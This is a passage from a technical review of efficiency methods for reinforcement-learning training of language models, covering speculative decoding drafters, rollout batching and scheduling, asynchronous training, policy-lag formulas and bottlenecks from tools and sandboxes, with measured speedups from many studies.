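Here *L* is the acceptance length, the first two times are for generating one token with each model, and the third is for checking the whole draft. Suppose the draft model takes 5% as long as the policy to generate a token. If checking the draft takes no longer than generating one token with the policy, the three-token example is 2.95/1.15 = 2.57 times as fast as ordinary decoding. On a compute-bound GPU, checking four positions can take four times as long as generating one token. The speedup is then 2.95/4.15 = 0.71, so drafting makes generation slower.

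Rejected tokens cause the loss. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that drafting five tokens at *a* = 0.8 requires 1.63 times as much arithmetic per finished token, even ignoring the drafter's own arithmetic. The extra arithmetic adds time unless the GPU would otherwise be waiting for memory.

### What makes drafting harder during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every step, so a drafter trained to imitate it gradually becomes less accurate, unlike a drafter for a finished model. According to Gholipour and colleagues, fewer of its guesses are accepted when the policy is changing quickly, for example early in training or after large updates, and when there is policy lag.

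Speculative decoding adds a drafter and its supporting software to GPU memory that is already crowded during training. Inference engines save time by recording sequences of GPU operations and replaying them, but each combination of batch size and drafting configuration needs its own recording, which takes more memory. In *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026), separate recordings for four configurations took 30.4 GB, compared with 7.8 GB for one. Grouping batch sizes and sharing recordings reduced the total to 10.7 GB.

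Large batches limit the speedup most, because they leave less arithmetic capacity idle. On four H100s with a 32-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues measured speedups of up to 3.62 times for one answer at a time and up to 2.48 times for 32 answers. Their method drafts a tree of alternative continuations, so the engine checks many more tokens than it can accept. The best number of tokens to check per answer fell from 64 for one answer to 16 for 32 answers, and checking 64 for each of the 32 reduced the speedup to 1.70 times. A synchronous rollout phase starts with a large batch and ends with a few long answers, so the best configuration changes within a step.

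### EAGLE-3 and n-gram drafting in NeMo RL

Iso and colleagues tested two kinds of drafter in the RL-Zero and RL-Think runs. EAGLE-3 is a small trained network that predicts the next tokens from the policy's internal activations. An n-gram drafter searches existing text for the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them, without using a network. They compared each drafter with ordinary decoding in the same system, so a speedup below 1 means drafting slowed generation.

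| Drafter | Acceptance length, RL-Zero | Generation speedup, RL-Zero | Acceptance length, RL-Think | Generation speedup, RL-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3, *k* = 3 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 2.77 | 1.53 |
| EAGLE-3, *k* = 5 | 4.35 | 1.44 | 3.23 | 0.84 |
| EAGLE-3, *k* = 7 | 5.06 | 1.21 | 3.48 | 0.71 |
| n-gram | 2.47 | 0.71 | 2.05 | 0.51 |

Longer drafts increased the acceptance length but slowed generation. Dividing the acceptance length by the speedup gives the time per cycle, measured in ordinary decoding passes. In RL-Zero, a cycle took 1.9 passes with three drafted tokens and 4.2 with seven. In RL-Think, the time rose from 1.8 to 4.9 passes, while the acceptance length rose only from 2.77 to 3.48. The n-gram drafter produced more than two tokens per cycle in both runs, but its cycles took 3.5 and 4.0 passes.

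The drafter's training data mattered about as much as the draft length. An EAGLE-3 drafter trained on general chat data gave speedups of 1.51x in RL-Zero and 1.19x in RL-Think, while one trained on answers to the problems used in the runs gave 1.77x and 1.53x. Continuing to train the chat-data drafter during reinforcement learning raised its speedups to 1.63x and 1.26x, less than half the improvement from starting with the better data. The same online training made almost no difference to the drafter already trained on the runs' problems.

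Iso and colleagues also project an end-to-end speedup of about 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion parameters, based on a simulation rather than a training run. The simulation uses 2,048 GB200 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic, a policy lag of up to two updates and five drafted tokens, and it assumes an acceptance length of 4. They say such projections show the size of the opportunity, and they put more weight on the trends than on the absolute numbers.

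Later measurements suggest that the projection is too optimistic for current software. In *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the same researchers, trained drafters alongside policies in nine policy-drafter combinations. With Qwen3.5-122B, the acceptance length was 4.90, but rollouts were only 1.72 times as fast and the whole step 1.43 times as fast. The simulator had projected a rollout speedup of 4.07 for a 235-billion-parameter model at an acceptance length of 5. With GPT-OSS-120B, the measured speedups were 1.48 for rollouts and 1.19 for the whole step.

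Both of these, like the 235-billion-parameter model, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so the GPU reads more weights when it checks several tokens at once than when it generates one. The two sets of numbers come from different models and cluster sizes, so they don't refute the projection, but a planner with a large mixture-of-experts model has better reason to assume an end-to-end speedup of 1.2 to 1.4 times than 2.5 times.

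### Other ways to keep up with a changing policy

Wang and colleagues train the drafter during the run, updating it in the same pass that updates the policy. The drafter learns from activations the policy has already computed, and its gradients are blocked from reaching the policy. With Qwen3-8B, this made rollouts 1.63 times as fast using EAGLE-3. DFlash and DSpark, two newer drafters that write a whole block of tokens in one pass, sped up rollouts by factors of 2.23 and 2.18, and the whole step by 1.88 and 1.83. The better drafter design thus added more speed than online training had in the earlier experiments. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, also describes an online-trained drafter, with speedups of about 2 for rollouts and 1.7 end to end.

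Agentic runs benefit less. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use simulated office tools over several turns, rollouts became 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast, but the whole training step became only 1.26 to 1.41 times as fast. Rollouts accounted for just 56% of the step time, and part of that was spent waiting for tools.

Hu and colleagues' system, TLT, trains its drafter on GPUs that have finished their rollouts and are waiting for the longest answers. It stops this training as soon as the last rollout ends. Answers that finish early are short, so TLT also trains the drafter on long answers saved from the previous step. Updating the drafter every ten steps was enough. The drafter has a single layer because layers must run one after another, and it was 2.4 times as fast as a conventional 24-layer drafter with about the same number of parameters.

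TLT starts drafting only when fewer than 32 answers remain on an engine. It occasionally tries different drafting configurations and otherwise uses the one that has recently produced the most tokens per second at the current batch size. On 64 GPUs, its end-to-end throughput was 1.7 to 2.1 times that of VeRL, a widely used open-source training framework. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a single machine, it was only 1.21 times VeRL's. Hu and colleagues averaged over three steps and used a drafter they had already trained, so these numbers exclude the period when the drafter is still learning.

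**Deriving the drafter from the policy.** Kim and colleagues copy the policy at every step and round the copy's weights to 4 bits. The copy needs no training, takes 1.3 to 2.6 seconds to prepare, and is never more than one step old. It has every layer of the policy, so it drafts much more slowly than a single-layer network, but the engine accepted 95% to 98% of its tokens. This high acceptance rate makes long drafts worthwhile, and the system used drafts of 5 to 11 tokens.

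For Qwen2.5-7B on eight A100s, speculative decoding cut rollout time by 24.2%, from 82.4 to 62.4 seconds, and the whole step by 15.6%, from 132.6 to 111.9 seconds. The baseline was VeRL with the vLLM inference engine and no drafting. With the shorter step, a cluster can complete 1.18 times as many runs in the same time. The two other models in the main comparison gained less, with steps 10.6% and 7.3% shorter.

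Switching drafting off for large batches was essential to the result for Qwen2.5-14B. Rollouts took 3.8% longer than with ordinary decoding when the 4-bit drafter was always on with the best fixed draft length, but 17.1% less time with automatic switching and an adjustable draft length. Across the models, the switch disabled drafting for only the first 6% to 11% of decoding steps.

Drafts can be copied from earlier rollouts, because training usually goes through the same problems several times and a policy often solves a problem in much the same words as before. *Beat the Long Tail* (Shao, Srivatsa et al., 2025) describes DAS, a system that stores recent answers to each problem in a suffix tree, an index that quickly finds the longest earlier passage matching the current text. DAS then proposes the continuation of that passage as the draft. It drafts the most text for problems that are likely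 to produce long answers and doesn't draft at all for short ones, because the longest answers determine when the step ends.

Compared with VeRL, DAS cut rollout time by more than 50% for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and by about 25% for Qwen3-8B on programming. The programming run was up to 15% slower without DAS's limits on draft length. Shao and colleagues report rollout times but not total step times, so estimating how many extra runs DAS allows also requires knowing the share of step time spent on generation.

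Pandey and colleagues' NgramRL system keeps a table of short token sequences for each prompt in CPU memory, so the drafter takes up no permanent space on the GPU. The table is empty during the first epoch, so drafting yields nothing then. Late in training, each forward pass of the policy produced between 3.60 and 7.77 tokens, depending on the model and task. A prefetcher looks up likely continuations while the GPU checks the previous draft. It made rollouts up to 1.38 times as fast as NgramRL without prefetching, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over ordinary decoding.

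*SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole previous answer to a problem as a draft. The current policy checks the draft in a single pass, the system keeps everything before the first rejection, and the policy writes the rest by ordinary decoding. Rollouts were 1.94 to 2.88 times as fast as with the same training algorithms without reuse. To achieve this, Liu and colleagues multiply the acceptance ratio *p*/*q* by a lenience factor of about 1.65, so the system keeps tokens that an exact test would reject. Without lenience, rollouts in their test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were only 1.22 times as fast.

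SPEC-RL is slightly inexact even without lenience. After a rejection, it samples from *p* instead of the positive part of *p* − *q*, the same mistake that made token A too common in the earlier example. An exact version would need the old policy's probabilities for every token at that position, but the cache holds only the probability of the token the old policy chose.

Moderate lenience did not visibly reduce average benchmark accuracy, which was 48.0% with the factor of 1.65 and 46.7% with ordinary GRPO. Reusing every old answer in full made rollouts 14.86 times as fast but reduced accuracy to 40.1%. Lenience changes the rollouts, so the policy may need a different number of steps than before, and any estimate of extra runs has to account for this. The speedup also may not carry over to other systems. When Kim and colleagues ran the method in their own system with the same lenience, rollouts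 took 2% to 5% longer than with ordinary decoding. The method reused between 4% and 50% of the tokens, depending on the model, and checking the old answers took 11 to 20 seconds per step.

The baselines and the quantities measured differ so much that the results don't form a ranking:

| Work | Source of drafts | Baseline | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | EAGLE-3, trained in advance | NeMo RL without drafting | Rollouts 1.5–1.8, step 1.35–1.41 |
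| Wang and colleagues | Three drafters, trained with the policy | NeMo RL without drafting | Rollouts 1.48–2.25, step 1.19–1.88 |
| Hu and colleagues | Single-layer drafter, trained on idle GPUs | VeRL | Step 1.7–2.1 on 64 GPUs |
| Kim and colleagues | 4-bit copy of the policy | VeRL with vLLM, without drafting | Rollouts 1.13–1.32, step 1.08–1.18 |
| Shao and colleagues | Recent answers to the same problem | VeRL | Rollouts about 2 (mathematics) and 1.3 (programming) |
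| Liu and colleagues | Previous answer, with lenience | Same algorithm without reuse | Rollouts 1.94–2.88 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Earlier answers to the same prompt | NgramRL without prefetching | Rollouts up to 1.38 |

Sampling temperature and answer length also affect the speedup. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and answers of up to 8,000 tokens in their main comparison. Their method shortened the step by 34.0% with a temperature of 0.6, which makes the policy more predictable, and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Shao and colleagues ran all their tests at a temperature of 0.6.

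### Why n-gram drafting fails in one study and works in another

Iso and colleagues found n-gram drafting slower than no drafting, while Pandey and colleagues present it as a good fit for reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement comes from which text the drafter searches. The usual n-gram drafter searches only the current prompt and answer, and one of this kind produced only 1.1 to 1.5 tokens per pass in Pandey and colleagues' tests. Their own drafter searches earlier answers to the same prompt, and an earlier answer contained 48% to 96% of a later one.

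The tasks also differ in how predictable their outputs are. Database queries, one of Pandey and colleagues' three tasks, are short and have a rigid form, and late in training the policy sometimes repeated its query from the previous epoch exactly. Long mathematical reasoning can continue in more ways. A drafter that copies a single token in effect gives it a *q* of 1, so the engine accepts it with probability *p*. If the policy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6, the engine rejects 40% of the guesses even from a drafter that always picks that token.

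Reusing earlier answers also requires a run that goes through its data more than once. Wang and colleagues drew 32 prompts per step from the same collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems that Iso and colleagues used. At that rate, the first pass takes over 500 steps, and during it a table of earlier answers would contain none for the prompts being drawn.

Pandey and colleagues measure success in tokens per pass, whereas Iso and colleagues measure time. NgramRL averaged 2.70 tokens per pass over the whole run for Qwen3-8B on programming problems, not much more than the 2.47 at which RL-Zero ran slower. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence that copying old answers can save time. They compared the duration of rollouts with VeRL's and limited drafting to the answers where it saves time.

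### Choosing a drafter, a draft length and a switch-off point

The choice of drafter depends mainly on how often prompts recur and how many runs the team plans. When answers are short and regular and training passes through the same problems many times, a table of earlier answers takes the least compute. For long reasoning, the team can first test any existing drafter for its model on its own prompts and at its training temperature. Public drafters may perform poorly. Those that Kim and colleagues tried on mathematics problems had acceptance lengths of 1.2 to 2.4, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 for a 4-bit copy of the policy. Such a copy is a reasonable choice when no good drafter exists and there is memory for a second set of weights a quarter the size of the policy's.

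Training a drafter on the right problems makes most sense for a series of runs that start from the same model, because every run can use it. In the earlier example, speculative decoding saved 388 GPU-hours per 1,000-step run. If the drafter took 1,000 GPU-hours to train, the total savings would exceed that during the third run. If its acceptance length declines during a run, the team can add online training.

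For a small trained drafter, three tokens is a sensible starting draft length. The team should try shorter and longer drafts and keep the length that gives the lowest generation time, rather than the highest acceptance length. Kim and colleagues adjust the draft length during training, increasing it when the acceptance length stays close to its maximum of *k* + 1 for several steps and reducing it when the acceptance length stays low.

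A rough calculation gives a first estimate of the batch size at which to switch off speculative decoding. On an H100, arithmetic on the weights becomes the bottleneck at about 295 tokens per pass. With three-token drafts (*k* = 3), the policy checks four positions per answer, so the gain begins to shrink at about 295/4 = 74 simultaneous answers. With an acceptance length of 2.95, it is gone by 74 × 2.95 = 218. For seven-token drafts, the numbers are 37 and 153. These limits ignore the drafter's own time and assume that the GPU reaches its peak speed, so the real switch-off point may be much lower. Long answers raise the switch-off point, because reading their KV cache leaves more arithmetic capacity idle.

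The team should therefore time generation with and without drafting at batch sizes from about 8 to 256, using answers of typical length. Drafting should begin at the largest batch size where it is clearly faster. Kim and colleagues require a predicted advantage of at least 5%. In a synchronous rollout phase the batch only shrinks, so one switch per step is enough. In an asynchronous system that keeps adding new prompts, the batch may never get that small, so the team should test at the engine's normal batch size.

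The last test compares the total time of whole training steps, including the time to prepare or train the drafter. It should also cover early training, when the policy changes fastest and a table of earlier answers is still empty. An experiment of only 80 steps may fall entirely within this early period.

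## Batching, scheduling and asynchronous generation

Speculative decoding speeds up generation of the answers a GPU is working on, and scheduling determines how many it works on at once. During a rollout phase, that number is often far below what the GPU could handle.

### Continuous batching and the long tail

Suppose an inference engine generates eight answers at once, seven of 2,000 tokens and one of 16,000, and starts no new ones until all eight are finished. The longest answer takes 16,000 forward passes, so the batch has 8 × 16,000 = 128,000 token slots. The answers fill 30,000 of them, or 23%.

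Continuous batching avoids this waste as long as requests are waiting. After each pass, the engine replaces finished answers with waiting requests. Common engines such as vLLM and SGLang work this way.

In synchronous training, however, the engine runs out of requests. Each step needs a fixed number of rollouts, and the next prompts must wait for the new weights. Once the last rollout has started, nothing replaces the answers that finish, so the batch shrinks until only the longest remain. These don't speed up much, because each pass must still read all the weights. At 4.8 milliseconds per pass, the earlier figure for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the seven short answers take about 10 seconds and the long one takes another 67. Extra copies of the model wouldn't help, since each answer runs on only one copy.

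Answer lengths are just as uneven in real batches. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800 GPUs with a 16,000-token limit on answers. Three quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the limit. The GPUs started a rollout phase at close to 80% utilization, then went idle one after another.

### Reusing prefixes

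All answers in a GRPO group share the same prompt. With prefix caching, the engine processes the prompt once and reuses its KV cache for every answer. This saves little time on mathematics problems. With 16 answers to a 500-token problem, the engine avoids processing 7,500 tokens, but the answers may take 100,000 tokens of much slower decoding.

Agents benefit more from prefix caching, because the input to each turn repeats all the earlier ones. If a rollout has 40 turns and each adds 500 tokens, an engine without a cache processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for an engine that keeps the cache. In Gao, Zhao and colleagues' *ROSE*, a study of agentic training by the same research group, prefill accounted for 77% of all tokens in one run and 86% in another. With only eight GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, prefix caching raised rollout throughput by up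 to 3.4 times.

The cache for a rollout is in the memory of one engine, which complicates scheduling. If every turn returns to that engine, some engines end up overloaded while others have little to do. For a 32-billion-parameter model, choosing an engine afresh at each turn made rollouts 1.08 times as fast as keeping each rollout on one engine. The figure rose to 1.48 when the scheduler also favoured the engine with the cached text.

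### Pausing the longest answers

A system can avoid waiting for the longest answers by pausing them. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts more rollouts than a step needs, stops generating once enough have finished, and saves the unfinished ones. The next step resumes them first, using the new weights. In the paper's tests, each step needed 256 rollouts, eight for each of 32 prompts, and the engine started 512.

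A group is ready only when all eight of its answers are complete. This causes little delay, because answers to the same problem tend to have similar lengths. In the GRPO runs, the standard deviation of answer length within a group was usually below 1,500 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 4,500 across a whole batch.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, using one machine with eight AMD MI300 GPUs. The engine generated an average of 22.5% more tokens per second than the same setup without pausing. The gain was 24% to 50% with GRPO and 9% to 14% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. If generation takes 70% of a step, the capacity formula gives 1.15 times as many runs for the average gain.

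This method introduces some policy lag even though generation and training still take turns. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions of the policy, although no rollout involved more than five versions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than without pausing, but the difference falls to 0.4 points when two of the twelve comparisons are excluded. The tests are therefore good evidence that pausing did no harm, but only weakly suggest that it improves learning.

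Pausing an agent is harder because its environment has to be paused too. When Chen and colleagues paused a coding agent's rollouts, they had to keep each sandbox alive with its files half edited, and they counted a rollout as failed if its sandbox failed during the pause. A newer policy then continued from edits it might not have chosen. They suspect this contributed to the run's low success rate. The engine had also deleted the paused rollouts' KV caches, so each rollout resumed with a large prefill.

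A simpler option is to start extra rollouts and throw away the unfinished ones, but this can waste a lot of work. In another run by Chen and colleagues, the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it started.

### Grouping long answers together

RollPacker keeps training synchronous but reorders the prompts. Suppose a step needs 128 prompts with eight answers each. In a "short round", the system starts 160 prompts with ten answers each, and keeps the first eight answers to the first 128 prompts that finish. The other 32 prompts go into a queue. After four short rounds the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs them in a "long round", with no extra answers and no early stopping. Most steps therefore avoid the longest answers, and all rollouts come from the current weights.

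A short round starts 1,600 answers to obtain 1,024. The extra answers add little time, because decoding is mostly memory-bound, but they take up cache space. In one test, the engine ran out of cache space and interrupted answers up to 1.79 times as often in short rounds as in long ones. RollPacker responds to these interruptions by spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs.

The baseline was VeRL, and the tasks were a mix of mathematics, programming and general questions. The speedups apply to the whole training step:

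| System | 7B model, 8k tokens, 16 GPUs | 14B model, 16k tokens, 32 GPUs | 32B model, 32k tokens, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered prompts only | 1.30 | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| With faster scoring | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.48 |
| Complete RollPacker | 2.03 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

Reordering accounts for most of the gain with long answers, but for the 7-billion-parameter model, faster scoring mattered more. RollPacker scores each answer as soon as it is finished instead of waiting for the batch. It also stops code tests early, basing the time limit for each test on how long correct answers have taken. With a fixed limit of 30 seconds, about 5% of programming answers ran until the limit and then failed. A team that already scores answers during generation should expect less than the headline speedup. Gao and colleagues also compared RollPacker with RLHFuse, another synchronous system, after adding their own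 faster scoring and early gradient computation to RLHFuse. RollPacker was 1.14, 1.68 and 2.24 times as fast on the three models.

They used all 128 of their H800s only in a scaling test with the 14-billion-parameter model, where throughput was about 2.2 times VeRL's.

In a short round, the system drops the two slowest answers to each prompt. These are usually the longest, so the policy learns from fewer long answers to those prompts. Gao and colleagues argue that reordering leaves the training data unchanged because the system eventually uses every prompt, but this argument doesn't account for the dropped answers. Validation scores stayed close to VeRL's over 80 steps, but the method is still a poor choice for an experiment on how answer length affects learning.

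### Matching the work to the hardware

The agentic training system RollArt sends each type of work to suitable hardware. In line with the earlier comparison of the two GPUs, it runs tasks with many turns on H800s and tasks with few turns and long reasoning on H20s. Environments run on CPU servers, and scoring runs on a serverless platform, a shared pool of machines available on demand.

Gao and colleagues tested RollArt on 96 H800s and 32 H20s, and the baselines on 128 H800s, a cluster that cost about a fifth more. With Qwen3-32B, RollArt's steps were 2.05 times as fast as in a synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as in one that trains on the previous step's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as in AReaL, an earlier fully asynchronous design. The researchers built all three baselines on RollArt's code and gave them its faster scoring and environment handling, so these comparisons are fairer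 than most.

Much of the 2.05-fold speedup comes from asynchrony, because training on the previous step's rollouts was already 1.52 times as fast as synchronous training. A test of hardware matching alone compared rollouts on 72 H800s with rollouts on a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, which cost about the same. Steps were 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast with the mix, a gain that a cluster with only one type of GPU would not get.

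They also ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which made rollouts only 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast for Qwen3-32B and 1.11 to 1.21 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model.

RollArt has also trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs for a week, with a single failure. The run demonstrates reliability at scale, but there was no other system to compare it with. Even with five generation GPUs for every training GPU, the training GPUs spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for rollouts. Adjusting the prefix cache and the split between generation and training GPUs made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast.

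### Efficiency and borrowed hardware

Some reported speedups come partly from using more hardware. In one RollArt test on 16 H800 GPUs, a judge model occupied four GPUs and used 6% of their capacity. Moving it to a serverless platform freed those four for generation and cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds, but the judging then ran on additional GPUs outside the cluster.

ROSE relies much more on borrowing. Companies that offer a model to users keep enough GPUs for peak demand, and in a replay of one day's traffic those GPUs used on average 19% of their compute and 14% of their memory. ROSE places a copy of the policy on these GPUs and generates rollouts whenever users' requests leave room. To update the copy quickly, it sends only the weights that changed, about 1% of the total per step for Qwen3-8B. Users' requests stayed within their latency limits.

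ROSE's end-to-end speedups of 1.3 to 3.3 times, mentioned earlier, are relative to systems that had only their own GPUs. The training cluster had at most 48 GPUs, and ROSE could borrow up to 16 more for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. Suppose a team with 48 GPUs borrows the equivalent of 24 more and gets 1.46 times the throughput. It completes 46% more runs in the same time with 50% more GPUs, so each run uses slightly more GPU time than before.

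An estimate of experiment capacity should therefore list borrowed GPU-hours separately. They help a team whose company has idle serving GPUs, but other teams can't reproduce the gain, and several teams can't all borrow the same GPUs. Comparing ROSE with a system that borrows temporary cloud GPUs gives a better measure of ROSE's own efficiency. In that comparison, Gao and colleagues found that rollouts were 1.20 to 1.26 times as fast with ROSE, partly because the supply of serving GPUs was larger and steadier.

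### Dividing GPUs between generation and training

Asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy without switching any between generation and training, provided that the two run at matching speeds. If a GPU can generate 2,000 tokens per second or train on 6,000, then 24 of 32 GPUs should generate and 8 should train, so that each group handles 48,000 tokens per second.

If a better engine makes generation 1.5 times as fast, training becomes the bottleneck and a third of the rollouts go unused. Reassigning GPUs so that 21 generate and 11 train lets the run process 63,000 tokens per second, about 1.3 times as many as before.

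The best split of GPUs between training and generation also changes as answers grow longer during training. VeRL's documentation page *Dynamic Resource Scheduling for Fully-Async Training* (July 2026) describes a module that lets training GPUs generate rollouts when they would otherwise be idle, then unload the inference weights before each update.

### How policy lag arises

A rollout falls behind the policy when the trainers update the weights while the rollout is being generated or while it waits to be used. *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) derives a formula for the average lag. The paper comes from Applied Compute, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning.

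Let *C* be the number of rollouts in progress at once, *B* the number used per update, and *m* the average length of the longest answer in a group divided by the average length of all answers. Let *ρ* be the speed of generation divided by the speed of training. When generation is slower (*ρ* < 1), the average lag is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{C\,m}{B} + \rho$$

The first term covers the time spent generating answers. A group takes as long as its longest answer, which takes *m* times as long as the average. In that time, *C* parallel slots complete about *Cm* answers, enough for *Cm*/*B* updates. The second term covers the time rollouts spend waiting for the trainers. While the trainers work on one batch, a fraction *ρ* of the next batch arrives, and those rollouts fall one more version behind before the trainers use them.

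When generation is faster (*ρ* > 1), finished rollouts pile up in a queue. If the queue holds at most *Q* batches and discards the oldest rollouts when full, the average lag is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{C\,m}{\rho B} + \frac{2Q + \rho - 1}{2\rho}$$

Dong and colleagues tested the formulas by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems:

| *C* | *B* | *Q* | *ρ* | Predicted lag | Measured lag | Seconds per update |
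|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | – | 0.62 | 3.38 | 3.03 | 72 |
| 120 | 120 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 137 |
| 120 | 240 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 270 |
| 240 | 120 | 1 | 0.85 | 3.09 | 3.15 | 106 |
| 128 | 128 | 2 | 1.07 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 141 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 | 1.14 | 2.25 | 2.01 | 143 |

Reducing the number of rollouts in progress from 240 to 120 cut the lag from 3.15 to 1.92 updates, but each update took 29% longer. Larger batches also reduced the lag but meant fewer updates per hour. Shortening the queue cut the lag by about a third and barely changed the time per update, so Dong and colleagues recommend a queue with room for only one batch.

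Lag depends on how much answer lengths vary within a group. Average length does not appear in the formulas, because longer answers delay the updates as much as they delay the rollouts. In one comparison, answers averaging 6,700 tokens with high variation had a lag of 2.37, while answers averaging 11,300 tokens with low variation had a lag of 1.85.

Updates are fastest when generation and training are exactly balanced. A team that wants less lag than that is usually better off giving generation slightly too few GPUs and letting the trainers wait a little. Giving training too few GPUs also slows updates, and it fills the queue with old rollouts. The exception is a run in which generation needs less than half as many GPUs as training, which is unusual for long reasoning or agent tasks.

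GRPO adds to the lag because a finished answer has to wait for the rest of its group. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a method that trains on each answer separately, which reduces both the average lag and the share of stale tokens. Without a group average, the method needs a value model, as PPO does.

Discarding every rollout above a certain lag biases training toward short answers, because long ones take more time to generate and so accumulate more lag. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues with very uneven answer lengths, a limit of one update reduced the average length of the answers used for training from 1,354 tokens to 897. Discarding the oldest rollouts when the queue was full left the average almost unchanged. RollArt discards rollouts by lag, so it may have the same bias.

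### When stale rollouts cost more than they save

Letting rollouts lag the policy by one update brings most of the gain in speed. When Gao and colleagues raised RollArt's limit from one update to as many as six, steps became at most 1.22 times as fast. The higher limit therefore saves no time if the policy needs at least 22% more steps. With Qwen3-32B, a limit of two updates helped early in training but took slightly longer to reach the target score, so they kept the limit at one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that admitting older rollouts slows early learning.

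Other runs tolerate much older rollouts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which a system training a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated enough rollouts for *N* updates at a time. GRPO's accuracy was essentially the same at *N* = 64 as at *N* = 8, and fell only at *N* = 128. At *N* = 64, the average rollout was about 32 updates old.

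These results differ so much partly because lag is measured in updates, while the harm depends on how far the policy has moved. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) argues that teams should choose the lag limit and the learning rate together, since a higher learning rate moves the policy further in the same number of updates. Lowering the learning rate can stabilize a run or only postpone its collapse. The harm also depends on the task. *Gradient-Aware Scheduling* reports that stale data does far more harm on hard programming tasks than on easy ones, because small changes in the policy disrupt the precise code that hard tasks need.

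A lag limit that worked for a small model on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a large coding agent. A team can compare two or three limits at its own learning rate and plot the score against GPU-hours. The runs need to be long, because an unstable run can improve for a while before it collapses, and an 80-step ablation might miss the collapse.

The training algorithm also affects how much lag is acceptable. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights, score each changed model and move the policy towards the changes that worked. In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026), one test on WebShop used fresh results for half of each batch and results up to 128 updates old for much of the rest. Training still worked with this much lag, but the final score was 66.4%, compared with 72.7% for synchronous training,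 a larger loss than the title suggests.

### Correcting for stale rollouts

The usual correction is importance sampling, which gives more weight to rollouts that the current policy is more likely to produce than the old one was. An exact correction for a whole answer multiplies the probability ratios of all its tokens, and the product can be very large. If the current policy makes each of 2,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million, and that one answer dominates the batch. According to *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, an article in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, reweighting keeps the stale data but makes the gradient noisier.

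GRPO uses a clipped ratio for each token, which limits noise but is only an approximate correction, and many tokens outside the clipping range have no effect on the update. As lag grows, more tokens fall outside the range, so each rollout contributes less to training. Part of each ratio may also come from differences between the inference engine and the training code, such as different number formats, rather than from lag.

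Some newer objectives leave out these ratios. The one proposed in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* kept accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% at every *N* from 8 to 128. This result is promising, but it comes from one small model. Reweighting cannot add attempts that the current policy would have made but the old one did not, or undo an old policy's edits in a sandbox.

A strict lag limit avoids these problems, but the blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* points out that it can reduce the throughput gained from asynchrony, because generation can no longer run as far ahead of training.

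### When tools and environments set the pace

Faster inference does little to shorten a rollout when the agent spends most of its time waiting for commands to finish. Suppose a rollout has 40 turns, each with 6 seconds of generation and 10 seconds of running a command, for a total of 640 seconds. Doubling the generation speed reduces the total to 520 seconds, which makes the rollout 1.23 times as fast.

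While one rollout waits for a tool, the engine can work on others, so the cluster loses throughput only if it can't run enough rollouts at once. With room for only 96 sandboxes, the cluster in this example completes 540 rollouts per hour. Doubling the generation speed raises that to 665. Doubling the number of sandboxes instead raises it to 1,080, as long as the engine can handle the load. Before working on inference, a team should therefore check how many rollouts are generating and how many are waiting for a tool.

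When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour because the team's account with the sandbox provider had a resource limit. They reduced the number to 96, which left the rollout system underused.

Starting an environment can also take a large part of each step. In the SWE-bench run that Gao and colleagues profiled for RollArt, a normal step took 366 seconds, including about 53 seconds to prepare containers. When environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and preparation took up 78% of the rollout time. Their production data suggest that such failures affect about one step in ten. At that rate, failures would add only about 4% to the average step in this run, much less than routine container preparation adds.

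In production, storing copies of the container images near the machines that use them solved most of this problem. More than 99.99% of environments then started within a minute.

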